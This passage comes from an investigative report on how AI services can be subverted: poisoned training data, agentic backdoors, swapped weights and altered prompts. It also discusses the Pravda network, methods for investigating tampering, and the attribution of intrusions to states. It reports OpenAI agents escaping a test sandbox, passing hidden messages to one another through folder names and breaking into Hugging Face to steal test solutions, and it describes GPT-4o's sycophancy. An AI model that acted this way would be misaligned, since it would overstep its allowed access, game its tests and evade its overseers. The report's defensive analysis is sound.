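At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 into the data, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated commenting. The comparison with the earlier experiment favours the attacker, though, because the planted texts averaged about 38 words, far shorter than that experiment's 1,680-token documents, so 250 such pages might contain much too little poisoned text. Commercial developers may also filter their data differently. The team also tried planting text through adverts, but none of it reached the dataset.

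Graf and colleagues also trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. With 0.1 per cent of the data poisoned, the largest model preferred the favoured company in 71.5 per cent of tests, against 52.5 per cent for a clean model. Ordinary instruction training cut the 19-point gap to less than 3 points. The smallest model kept about 40 per cent of its bias, so in this experiment larger models lost more of their bias.

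Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found the reverse in October when they planted a backdoor. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, again with 0.1 per cent poisoned. They then used clean post-training to turn each model into an agent that types commands into a computer. The backdoor made the agent download and run a program chosen by the attacker. Its trigger was a file path containing a particular company's name. Such a path could appear on that company's machines without further action by the attacker.

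After all the clean training, the trigger worked at least once in 32 tries on 13.1 per cent of test requests for the smallest model, 51.9 per cent for the middle one and 92.7 per cent for the largest. Without a trigger, the agents almost never ran the command. They also did as well as clean models on ordinary tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have missed the backdoor. A rare string of symbols, used as the trigger instead, worked on only 10.5 per cent of requests in the largest model.

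These two results are hard to compare directly, but the difference between a bias and a backdoor may explain much of the gap. Post-training changes the ordinary answers in which a bias appears, but clean training never triggers a backdoor, so nothing in that training works to remove it.

Hu and colleagues' main experiment used far more than 250 poisoned documents. The poison made up 0.1 per cent of the training data, which came to 100 million tokens, or roughly 500,000 documents. When they cut it to 2,500 documents and used the rare string, the backdoor worked on only 1.4 per cent of requests, in a single training run. They expect commercial models to be at least as vulnerable as the largest model they tested, but lacked the resources to test this. Many developers also train on high-quality text between pretraining and post-training, and the effect of this stage on such poison is unknown.

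Filtering the data might not help. Hu and colleagues' most effective documents were ordinary prose, with no odd format for a filter to catch. Banerjee and Aarne describe two other recent findings that suggest filtering post-training data is also difficult. In one, an AI judge that knew exactly how the attack worked still failed to pick out the poisoned examples. In the other, a model acquired a backdoor although neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour appeared in its training data.

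### Altered weights

An attacker who can write to the storage where a developer or host keeps a model's weights can tamper with the model without influencing its training. Crude edits, such as setting many of the weights to zero, would sabotage the model, but Banerjee and Aarne expect developers to notice them quickly because the model would suddenly perform worse than its saved copies. They worry more about a swap, in which the attacker trains a poisoned version elsewhere and replaces the real one with it. The attacker would probably have to start from the real weights to make a convincing substitute, so a swap is likely to follow a theft of those weights.

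Swapping a model's weights for altered ones is the easiest kind of subversion to reverse. The developer can compute a checksum (a short fingerprint of the file's contents), compare it with a signed record, and restore the genuine weights if the two don't match. This fails if the attacker can change the record too, or if the model was already poisoned when the developer signed the record.

The intruder on NEAR AI's model server had close to the access needed for a swap. There is still little research on attacks of this kind. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviewed 116 papers and found no benchmark that tests for attacks hidden in weights or training data. One of those papers demonstrated an attack that targeted individual neurons, the small computing units inside a model, and survived safety training.

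### Altered prompts and filters

An attacker needs no knowledge of machine learning to change a system prompt, only an account with permission to edit it. One added sentence could make a pharmacy's chatbot recommend ibuprofen to everyone, including people whose blood-pressure tablets may make it a bad choice. The change would take effect with the next request. A similar change to the developer's own settings for a popular app could affect every user.

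Filters block answers rather than write them, so an attacker who loosens them only lets through answers that the service would otherwise have blocked. The damage depends on what users ask for and what the model will produce.

An unauthorised prompt change has already publicly embarrassed an AI developer. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt and did not accuse a state. Restoring the prompt was enough to stop these replies, without any repair to the model's weights.

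### The Pravda network

The best-known state-linked attempt to influence chatbots involved no break-in. In February 2024, the French government agency VIGINUM exposed a coordinated group of websites, now usually called the Pravda network, that spread pro-Russian propaganda in many European languages. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a multilingual model, puts the number of sites at over 190. The network published 3.6 million articles in 2024. According to Pulse-Z, the British think tank Institute for Strategic Dialogue counted up to 23,000 articles a day in May 2025.

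The network's sites publish an enormous amount, but hardly anyone reads them. From this, the American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit, inferred that the network's main purpose was probably to feed AI models, a tactic known as "LLM grooming", according to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025). The network's link to the Russian state is less precise than "Kremlin" in many headlines suggests. EU sanctions cover the sites, which supports a grade of at least "tolerated" on Healey's scale, but a higher grade would need evidence of government money or orders.

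Whether this counts as a compromise depends on how the articles reach the user. If they enter the training data and change the weights, they alter the model without the developer's consent. If a chatbot finds an article in a web search and repeats it, the service is working as designed but using a bad source. A link in the answer suggests that the chatbot used a search, but an answer without a link could have come from either route. Blocking the sites would stop the chatbot from finding the articles in searches, but it would not undo any change to the weights.

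In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's false stories in 33 per cent of their answers. European academics later got a different result. They put each prompt to each model four times, on different computers in Manchester and Bern, because a chatbot's answers vary between attempts. Riddle thinks the difference in methods probably explains the discrepancy, and notes that NewsGuard has not fully disclosed its method. The academics found that chatbots drew on pro-Kremlin sites more often when a question had little coverage elsewhere. These gaps in coverage, known as data voids, can cause trouble even without grooming, because a search engine can return only what exists.

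Later audits show that results depend on the questions chosen. Euronews' *AI chatbots are spewing Russian propaganda, study finds* (2025) reported that the Institute for Strategic Dialogue found Russian material in one in five answers about Ukraine, and more often when the questions were biased or malicious. In July 2026, the think tank Demos examined 3,000 answers about claims from a sanctioned Russian organisation. About one in six supported the claims and 52 per cent rebutted them, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026). In October, Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) deliberately picked topics that mainstream outlets hadn't covered, and two models repeated contested or false claims in about 70 per cent of the answers it counted. These figures measure how chatbots handle hard questions that ordinary users would rarely ask.

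The latest measurements come from a much larger test, published in December and described in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026). Greene and Shapiro put 6,000 questions, generated from both Kremlin propaganda and news about Ukraine, to five leading models and collected nearly 90,000 answers. Fewer than 10 per cent of the answers matched Kremlin narratives, even when the questions came from propaganda, and the rate was lower still for ordinary questions. When the models did present the Kremlin's view, they challenged it more than half the time. They sometimes cited Pravda sites but cited reliable news sources far more often.

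For *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), a NATO-accredited research centre in Riga collected 18,263 answers from four AI assistants during Latvia's parliamentary election and examined their citations. Sources owned or influenced by a hostile state appeared in 34.6 per cent of Russian-language answers, 9.8 per cent of English ones and 4.0 per cent of Latvian ones. The Pravda network accounted for only 1 per cent of those citations, and openly Russian state media and institutions for most of the rest. The share of answers citing such sources did not rise before the vote, so the researchers mainly blame how the assistants choose sources rather than a coordinated campaign. The answers were generally factual but rarely identified a source as state-owned.

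These two studies suggest that the Pravda network has had little success so far, at least with leading chatbots. Russian speakers are much more exposed to Russian state sources, but mostly to openly state-affiliated ones. Neither study rules out that model weights have absorbed some of the network's content, which citation counts can't detect. The developers of TildeOpen removed the network's sites from their training data, and believed they were the first to filter out Russian state propaganda in this way.

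### Which tampering would end in court

People sue when they know they have suffered a loss and can say what caused it. Ynetnews' *From Russia to Iran* describes a customer who sued Air Canada after its chatbot misstated the airline's refund policy, and a ruling that held the airline responsible. The customer lost money because of a single wrong answer, with no attacker involved.

An altered system prompt could produce many such cases in an afternoon, each with a customer who can show what the chatbot said. The backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted could also lead to claims, since a company whose coding agent downloads a stranger's program may later discover a break-in and find the command in its logs. False accusations are visible at least to the people they name. In the Demos study, a model from the French developer Mistral confirmed a false story that senior Ukrainian officials were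 involved in mining cryptocurrency at state power stations. An official named in such an answer would have reason to complain, whether the story came from the weights or from a web search.

A slight political bias is much less likely to bring a lawsuit, because no individual reader can point to a loss. Sabotage that makes a model slightly slower or less capable would probably drive customers away before it led to a court case. Subtly insecure code could do far more damage and still stay hidden. In Banerjee and Aarne's scenario of a poisoned coding assistant, the attackers keep the number of flaws within the normal range for AI-written software, so each one looks like an ordinary bug.

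Tampering can also stay hidden when the harm it causes is obvious. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical electricity company whose AI assistant reads manuals and incident reports. An attacker corrupts one of those sources, the assistant recommends an unsafe but plausible switching operation, and a tired operator accepts it. If the power went out, customers would know to blame the company, but the first suspect would probably be the operator rather than the corrupted source.

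## Telling tampering from ordinary failure

Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot begins telling people who take blood-pressure tablets that ibuprofen is safe for all of them. Someone may have tampered with the service. The developer or the pharmacy may have broken it by accident, through a bad update or a careless system prompt. Or a user may have provoked the answers, perhaps by asking the chatbot to play a reckless doctor, and then posted the replies without the request. These explanations imply different things about when the answers began, who received them and what the records contain.

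| Evidence | Tampering | A mistake by the developer or pharmacy | Provocation by a user |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the answers began | At a change nobody approved, or at a normal release if the training data was poisoned | Usually at an approved release or settings change | Whenever the user tried the trick |
| Who receives them | Everyone, or only people whose requests contain a trigger | Anyone who asks similar questions | The user, and anyone who copies the trick |
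| Running weights and settings | Differ from the approved versions, unless the tampering came before approval | Usually match the approved versions | Match the approved versions |
| The same requests on an older, clean copy | Mostly harmless answers | Mostly harmless answers, if the mistake is recent | Harmful answers again |

Provocation is fairly easy to distinguish from tampering and honest mistakes. Those two are much harder to tell apart, especially when someone poisoned the training data before the developer approved the model, because the weights and settings then match the record, just as they would after an honest mistake.

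### Checking the weights and settings

The quickest test is to compare the checksum of the weights on each server with the developer's signed record. Banerjee and Aarne recommend doing this periodically, ideally through a hardware-enforced channel, because an intruder who controls a server could otherwise make it report the right checksum while running the wrong model.

If the checksum of a model's weights file differs from the one recorded at approval, the file has changed since then. The change may not be sabotage, because hosts often convert weights to a less precise format to save money, which also changes the checksum. If the checksums match and the record is genuine, nobody has swapped the weights, but someone could still have poisoned the training data, altered the prompt or loosened the filters.

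The investigator then reviews changes to the system prompt, the filters, the server software and the rules that decide which model answers which request. Banerjee and Aarne want more than one person to authorise each deployment, and they want logs to record who approved it, what tests they ran and how they meant the model to behave. With good logs, an investigator can find an altered prompt in minutes by comparing the running version with the last approved one. But a log entry identifies an account, so a thief with an employee's password will appear as that employee. An intruder with enough access could also delete the entry, unless the log is tamper-proof.

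### Replaying 10,000 requests

If the records look normal, or contain a change whose effect is unclear, the investigator can resend old requests to both the suspect system and a clean copy from before the trouble.

The numbers in this example are hypothetical. The pharmacy draws 10,000 requests at random from its logs and runs each one once on the suspect system and once on the clean copy. Pharmacists mark the harmful answers without knowing which system produced them. They find 40 from the suspect system (0.40 per cent) and 2 from the clean copy (0.02 per cent).

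Language models choose their words partly at random, so one system can answer the same request differently on two runs. Could luck explain the gap? Assume that the two systems are equally safe and that no request went wrong on both. Each of the 42 harmful answers was then as likely to come from one system as from the other, like the toss of a fair coin. There is 1 way for none of the 42 to fall on the clean copy, 42 ways for one to do so and 861 ways for two, so the chance of two or fewer is

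(1 + 42 + 861) ÷ 2⁴² ≈ 0.0000000002,

or about one in five billion. If the clean copy's two failures came from requests that also went wrong on the suspect system, luck is an even worse explanation. The usual 95 per cent margin puts the true gap between about 0.25 and 0.51 percentage points.

Users' tricks can't fully explain why the systems behave differently, because the clean copy received the same tricks and nearly always answered harmlessly. To find out what changed, the investigator can restore one part of the suspect system at a time. If restoring the old system prompt alone cuts the count of harmful answers from 40 to 3, most of the problem is in the prompt.

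It is still unclear who caused the difference. A spy who edits the prompt and an employee who pastes the wrong paragraph into it could produce the same 40 answers. Evidence should shift belief from one explanation to another only if it is more likely under the second than under the first. An investigator who thought beforehand that a mistake was twenty times as likely as tampering should therefore think much the same after seeing the difference.

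A replay that finds no difference between the two copies doesn't rule out tampering either. If both come from the same poisoned training run, each might give 40 harmful answers. The sample could also miss a backdoor with a rare trigger. If one request in a million contains the trigger, a random sample of 10,000 requests has about a 1 per cent chance of including it.

The method also needs complete records. The investigator has to give the clean copy the earlier messages in each conversation and any web pages the chatbot found, or it will be responding to different input. With a retention limit like Azure's thirty days, the most useful requests may already have been deleted.

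### Searching for poison and backdoors

An investigator who knows what went wrong can search the training data for text that might have caused it, such as documents that recommend ibuprofen to everyone. Banerjee and Aarne consider this more tractable than searching for poisoned data in general, but still an open problem.

Their arithmetic for general filters is discouraging. They assume that about 287,000 tokens of poison can plant a backdoor in a model of any size. Against a filter that catches 99.9 per cent of poison, an attacker needs a thousand times as much, or 287 million tokens. A very large model might train on 100 trillion tokens, so the poisoned share would be

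287,000,000 ÷ 100,000,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000029, or 0.00029 per cent.

The calculation also assumes that the filter never discards harmless text, which real filters do.

Some poisoned training data looks harmless even when a person reads it. In "subliminal learning", one model writes innocuous text, and a second model trained on that text picks up the first model's traits, as long as both come from the same base model. Banerjee and Aarne know of no technique that detects this.

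A search that finds nothing therefore proves little. Finding suspect documents isn't proof of tampering either, because people also write bad medical advice for innocent reasons. The most direct further test is to retrain the model without those documents and see whether the behaviour disappears. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, considers such "ablation" experiments helpful for investigating serious incidents. However, retraining a large model is expensive, and two training runs on the same data can produce somewhat different models.

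The last test is to audit the finished model for backdoors. A black-box audit examines the model's answers to prompts, while a white-box audit examines its weights and internal activity. Banerjee and Aarne think black-box audits are unlikely to find even simple backdoors. Ordinary tests did not reveal the backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted. Even an auditor who guessed its trigger might have had to try it many times before an agent ran the command.

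Banerjee and Aarne say that white-box audits can often find backdoors that black-box audits miss, but they give no detection rate and expect attackers to design backdoors that evade each new method. A clean result from either kind of audit is therefore weak evidence that nobody tampered with the model. Finding a backdoor would be much stronger evidence of tampering, because a model is very unlikely to learn by accident to download a stranger's program whenever a particular company's name appears in its input.

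### Grok's "unauthorized modification"

When Grok started bringing up "white genocide" in May 2025, outsiders could see that users hadn't prompted it to. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) gives the example of a baseball podcast that had asked about a player's statistics. The same political topic appeared in replies to many unrelated questions, which suggested that somebody had changed Grok's instructions.

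xAI agreed, after ignoring reporters' questions for more than a day, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. The company announced that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the Grok bot on X at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reported xAI's admission that the change had circumvented its review process, and its promise of new checks on employees. xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for biased answers in February, as The Decoder (2025) noted.

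The promised checks suggest that an employee made the change, but xAI didn't name anyone. It also didn't say what had happened to the staff involved, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. If xAI's account is right, the incident was a compromise, because somebody altered the service without authority.

Outsiders could read Grok's replies until someone deleted many of them. They could also see that the replies stopped within hours, which fits xAI's statement that it had restored the old prompt. They could not see the log entry, the account that made the change, or whether a manager had approved it.

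xAI then began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could review every change, as IT-Online reported. This makes approved changes easier to follow. But someone who circumvents xAI's review would have little reason to update the public copy, and outsiders can't easily check that the published prompt is the one Grok is running.

### A failure without an attacker

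OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, over 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model was sycophantic, flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial in separate tests. One rewarded the model in training for answers that users had given a thumbs-up, and users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

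The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and a small group of trial users liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process and released the update anyway. By Sunday 27 April, staff could see that the model was misbehaving. They changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

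The tests for tampering would have given mixed results here. If OpenAI's account is right, the weights should have matched the approved record and the change log should have shown a normal release. A replay of old requests would probably have found a large difference from the previous version, similar to what a saboteur could cause. Only the record of approval would have shown that OpenAI had made the change itself, and outsiders couldn't see that record. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. It did not attribute the problem to hostile users rigging the ratings.

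Both companies relied on their own records, but OpenAI's account is more believable. OpenAI gave a detailed technical explanation and admitted overriding its own testers. xAI admitted a gap in its review process but blamed the act itself on someone it did not identify.

### Who holds the evidence

The developer usually controls the signed records, the change logs and the training data, and it shares users' requests with its hosts and business customers. Stan (2026) reported in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* that Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts to identify four cybersecurity evaluations in which its models had reached the open internet. An outsider could not have done that search without Anthropic's help.

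A developer may gain from blaming a failure on an intruder, since the victim of a foreign government is likely to get more sympathy than a company that ignored its own testers. A developer may also prefer to hide a real break-in, so its silence isn't good evidence that nothing happened.

Sometimes the developer doesn't know what caused an incident either. In July 2026, OpenAI models that had escaped from a test environment broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to steal the test's solutions. Hugging Face contacted the FBI. The Decoder reported that OpenAI took at least a week after the first misbehaviour to discover that its models were responsible.

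OpenAI then let three outside researchers examine what the models had done. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe their six days of work on OpenAI's premises in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They state that, apart from exceptions they noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions. They could read the transcripts of the model mainly responsible but could not replay them on it, because OpenAI had shut the model down and locked it away.

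### Whether the new assessors could check a claim of sabotage

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both gave outside assessors longer access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR was getting access similar to an employee's. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

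Redactions can remove most of the evidence a reader would need. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic let the evaluators publish their main conclusions but redacted more than half of the evidence they had found most informative. The evaluators were free to say so. When a committee of the British House of Commons asked about the redactions, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), declined to supply the missing material and accepted that its absence "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

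OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors in November, all of whom will study how OpenAI's models behave or how it tests and monitors them:

- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which is training by reward. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes this plan.
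- Goodfire will analyse the inside of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Its methods are the closest to a white-box audit.
- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not "employee-like".

None of these plans includes a search for tampering by outsiders. METR's team at Anthropic is probably best placed to do this, because it has the broadest access. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims. A developer's claim that an intruder changed its prompt is specific enough that evaluators could check it the same way.

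To tell an intruder from a careless employee, an assessor would need signed weight records, change logs and records of who logged in to which server. METR's list of requests after the Hugging Face incident, as The Decoder reports it, does not mention these. METR had misbehaving AI agents in mind, and asked that independent investigators be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. That access would be enough for a replay and a search for poisoned data.

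Publishing the result would be difficult too. Apollo Research can't publish what OpenAI's employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's full findings. A developer would want to redact login records and details of an intrusion, sometimes for good security reasons, so the public might see an assessor's conclusion with little of the evidence behind it.

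Even so, the conclusion of an assessor who had seen the logs would be better evidence than the developer's word. How much better would depend on what the assessor saw and how they reported it. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledged in September that no standards yet exist for either in embedded evaluation.

Assessors who arrive after an incident must also consider that the developer has had time to edit its records. A developer could reduce this concern by giving an outsider a daily checksum of its weights, prompts and change logs. The checksums would reveal almost nothing about the contents, but if the developer later altered an old record, the record would no longer match the outsider's checksum.

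## Attributing an intrusion to a state

Suppose the pharmacy's investigators find that an outsider stole an employee's password and used it to rewrite the chatbot's prompt. They may also know the internet address the thief connected from. Before they can blame a government, they have to work out who was using that address and then who those people were working for, a process security researchers call attribution.

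The IP address behind an intrusion often leads only to a rented server or another victim's computer. Security companies can often learn more by linking the intrusion to earlier ones that look like the work of the same group, which they give a label such as UNC1069. Linking that group to a government is harder. When a company blames a "state-sponsored group", it often relies on earlier research for the claim of state sponsorship.

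### Kinds of evidence

Malware is often the most useful clue. Groups tend to improve their old programs instead of writing new ones, so unusual code can connect a new intrusion to an old one. The connection is weaker if the group has sold, shared or lost control of its code.

Investigators also compare the servers, domain names and accounts that the attackers used. Groups reuse this infrastructure too, but a rented server passes to a new customer when the lease ends, and thousands of people may share one commercial VPN (a service that hides where its users connect from). Other evidence comes from the attackers' working hours, the languages they write in and the techniques they prefer, and from their choice of victims, which may suggest who wanted the stolen data. This evidence is weaker, because many groups have similar habits and interests, and an attacker can easily fake a time zone or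 a few words of Russian.

Governments have secret intelligence as well. They intercept messages, recruit informants, break into attackers' computers and order companies to hand over records. This evidence can settle a case, but outsiders can rarely check it.

Investigators can combine clues by multiplying odds. Suppose an investigator starts with odds of 1 to 4 (20 per cent) that a certain group was responsible. She finds malware that is 20 times as likely to turn up if the group did it than if somebody else did, and a server address that is 5 times as likely. The odds become

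1/4 × 20 × 5 = 25 to 1, or about 96 per cent.

The multiplication is valid only if the clues are independent. Somebody who wanted to frame the group might copy its malware and rent the same server. If the server's address adds no evidence beyond the malware, the odds are only 5 to 1, a probability of about 83 per cent.

Few investigators publish numbers like these. They usually write "moderate confidence" or "high confidence", phrases borrowed from intelligence agencies. In American intelligence reports, high confidence means that good evidence supports a judgement, though the judgement may still be wrong. Security companies don't always define the phrase.

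### UNC1069 and the Axios compromise

Google attributed the poisoning of the Axios package to UNC1069 on 31 March 2026, the day it happened. *North Korea-Nexus Threat Actor Compromises Widely Used Axios NPM Package* (Larsen, Lenz and colleagues, 2026) describes UNC1069 as a financially motivated group with links to North Korea, active since at least 2018.

Their best evidence is the backdoor the poisoned package installed. They call it WAVESHAPER.V2 and consider it a direct successor to WAVESHAPER, which researchers had already tied to UNC1069. The new version formats its messages differently and accepts more commands. But both versions contact the attackers' server in the same pattern and store further malware in the same folders, one of which is named to look like an Apple system file. Both also attach the same unusual label to their messages. In the new version, the label identifies the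 sender as Internet Explorer 8 on Windows XP, even when the infected computer is a Mac.

This is strong evidence if UNC1069 has not shared its code. Anyone with a captured copy of WAVESHAPER could imitate the label and the folder names, but reproducing so much of the program's behaviour would take more work. The Hacker News reported that the security company CrowdStrike had independently matched the Mac version to malware it calls ZshBucket. The two share a lot of code, including function names, and CrowdStrike had seen only one North Korean group use ZshBucket.

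The researcher Giuseppe Massaro also found that a folder path in the Mac program contained the word "macWebT". He connected it to "webT", part of the malware that the North Korean group BlueNoroff used in 2023 and 2024. This is weak evidence by itself, because a forger can name a folder anything.

The infrastructure evidence varies in strength. Someone had connected to the attackers' server through the commercial service AstrillVPN, using an exit point that UNC1069 had used before. This is moderately strong evidence, but other customers could have used the same exit point, and Google didn't publish how many did or when UNC1069 last used it. Google also found that the server was on the same hosting network as machines historically linked to the group. This is weak evidence because a hosting network can have thousands of unrelated customers.

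The method is consistent with North Korea but not unique to it. Taylor Long, a senior analyst at Google, told The Hacker News that several North Korean groups had used malicious npm packages and tricked people into helping them, as the Axios attackers tricked the package's maintainer. But other criminals were also poisoning packages that month. The victims provide little evidence of who was responsible, because the attack affected anyone who installed Axios at the wrong time. Long's team had seen no theft of cryptocurrency, UNC1069's usual activity, but it could see little of what the attackers did after getting in.

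Microsoft blamed a North Korean state-sponsored group that it calls Sapphire Sleet, and CrowdStrike blamed, with moderate confidence, a group that it calls Stardust Chollima. Each company defines its groups differently, so these labels may cover many of the same people. The three companies' agreement supports the attribution, but less strongly than three independent findings would, because all three had the same malware to examine.

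The case against UNC1069 is good, but none of the published evidence from the Axios attack itself shows that a North Korean official ordered or knew of it. Long said that North Korean hackers have a mandate to raise revenue, which would put the attack at "state-ordered" or higher on Healey's scale. That grade depends on earlier research into who these hackers are.

### Olympic Destroyer

Attackers have already tried once to frame BlueNoroff, part of the North Korean group Lazarus. On 9 February 2018, the malware Olympic Destroyer disrupted thousands of computers that supported the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. Some researchers noticed similarities to Chinese groups, and others to Lazarus.

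Analysts at the Russian security company Kaspersky described on its research site, Securelist, how they tested the link to Lazarus. They had administrator access to an infected server at a Pyeongchang hotel. The malware erased files much as BlueNoroff's did, by overwriting them with zeroes in blocks of 4,096 bytes. The analysts considered this weak evidence of a link. They then found what looked like much stronger evidence, an identical "Rich header".

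A Rich header is a hidden record that Microsoft's programming tools write into a program. It lists the tools that built the program and how many components each one produced. Two programs are unlikely to have identical headers unless the same people built them on similar machines. Kaspersky's researchers called the match "a big shock", according to Security Affairs.

The analysts then checked whether the header matched the program. The header listed Visual Studio 6, development tools from 1998. But the program referred to a Windows component that didn't exist when those tools came out, and it began with code that only Visual Studio 2010 produces. The analysts rebuilt a nearly identical program with the 2010 tools and got a completely different header. The attackers must have copied theirs from a BlueNoroff program.

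Another version of the malware had a genuine header. Its time stamp was 10:42 on the day of the attack, over an hour and a half after the hotels were hit, and it no longer waited 60 minutes before shutting a computer down. Kaspersky suspects the attackers were in a hurry and forgot to replace the header with the forged one.

Kaspersky had found the match on 13 February but didn't announce a link to Lazarus because the match seemed too good to be true. SBS reported that the Kaspersky researcher Vitaly Kamluk was certain somebody had planted the forged evidence but didn't know who was behind the attack.

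More than two years later, in October 2020, a U.S. grand jury charged six officers of Unit 74455 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment*. It accused two of them, Yuriy Andrienko and Petr Pliskin, of writing parts of Olympic Destroyer. The alleged motive was retaliation after Russian athletes were banned from competing under their flag. Silicon UK's *US DoJ Charges Six Russian GRU Officers For Cyberattacks* reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also blamed the GRU, with high confidence.

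The charges are far more specific than most public attributions because they name people, their unit and what each allegedly did. But no trial has tested them, and the announcement doesn't explain how investigators identified the two programmers.

The attribution to UNC1069 looks stronger after this comparison. The 2018 forgers copied a short record that did not match the rest of the program. In the Axios malware, the resemblance extends to how the program works, and nobody has published a contradiction of the kind Kaspersky found. The folder path, however, is the kind of detail a forger would plant.

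### The Hugging Face intrusion

For five days after Hugging Face announced the break-in of July 2026, the public didn't know that the AI agents responsible were OpenAI's.

OpenAI's technical report traces the intrusion to ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI was running it on an unreleased research model and on GPT-5.6 Sol, with safeguards reduced to measure the models' full ability. The agents worked in isolated computing environments called sandboxes and were supposed to get software packages only through an internal store called Artifactory. From 8 July, they used a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. They also left messages in the names of Artifactory folders so that agents in separate test runs could share what they had found.

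The agents inferred that Hugging Face might have the test's solutions. On 10 July, one agent found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and shared them. Agents also took over an unprotected program run by a customer of the cloud company Modal and used it as a base.

On 11 July, an agent uploaded a dataset designed to make Hugging Face's servers return their own files, including passwords. Another flaw then let agents run commands on those servers. The agents sent instructions through a public Hugging Face dataset, which their malware checked every five seconds. In less than 13 hours, they went from one machine to administrator access on several clusters of machines. They eventually ran code on 41 of the servers that process datasets and downloaded four private code repositories.

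Hugging Face later recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions. In a summary quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), it concluded that the only customer content they read was five datasets that seemed to be connected to ExploitGym and a related test, CyberGym. Most of the actions failed, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). A Hugging Face employee told Forlini that whenever an agent sent a destructive command to a cloud service, it asked the service only to simulate the result. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July. By then they had been inside for about two and a half days (Dubach, *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*), and the whole campaign had lasted about four and a half.

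Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

On 19 July, an alarm alerted OpenAI's staff to agents attacking the company's systems. On 20 July, the staff found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored in an account at an outside company, and they asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two because its intruder had taken them. Its investigators had also found the same outside account and the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) publicly admitted that its models were responsible.

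Public attribution rarely has evidence this strong. Two organisations with separate records found the same stolen credentials, storage account and server, and the company responsible admitted it, against its own interest. OpenAI might have worked it out sooner, since an alarm on 27 June led its staff to ExploitGym agents scanning the internal network, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.

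### The five days before OpenAI's admission

By 20 July, Hugging Face had published enough to rule out very little.

| What Hugging Face had disclosed | If spies did it | If criminals did it | If a test got out of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI agent took many thousands of actions | Plausible | Plausible | Plausible |
| Its software seemed to be based on a security-research tool | Plausible | Plausible | Likely |
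| It took credentials and reached internal datasets | Likely | Likely | Plausible |
| There was no sign of tampering with public models | Likely | Likely | Likely |
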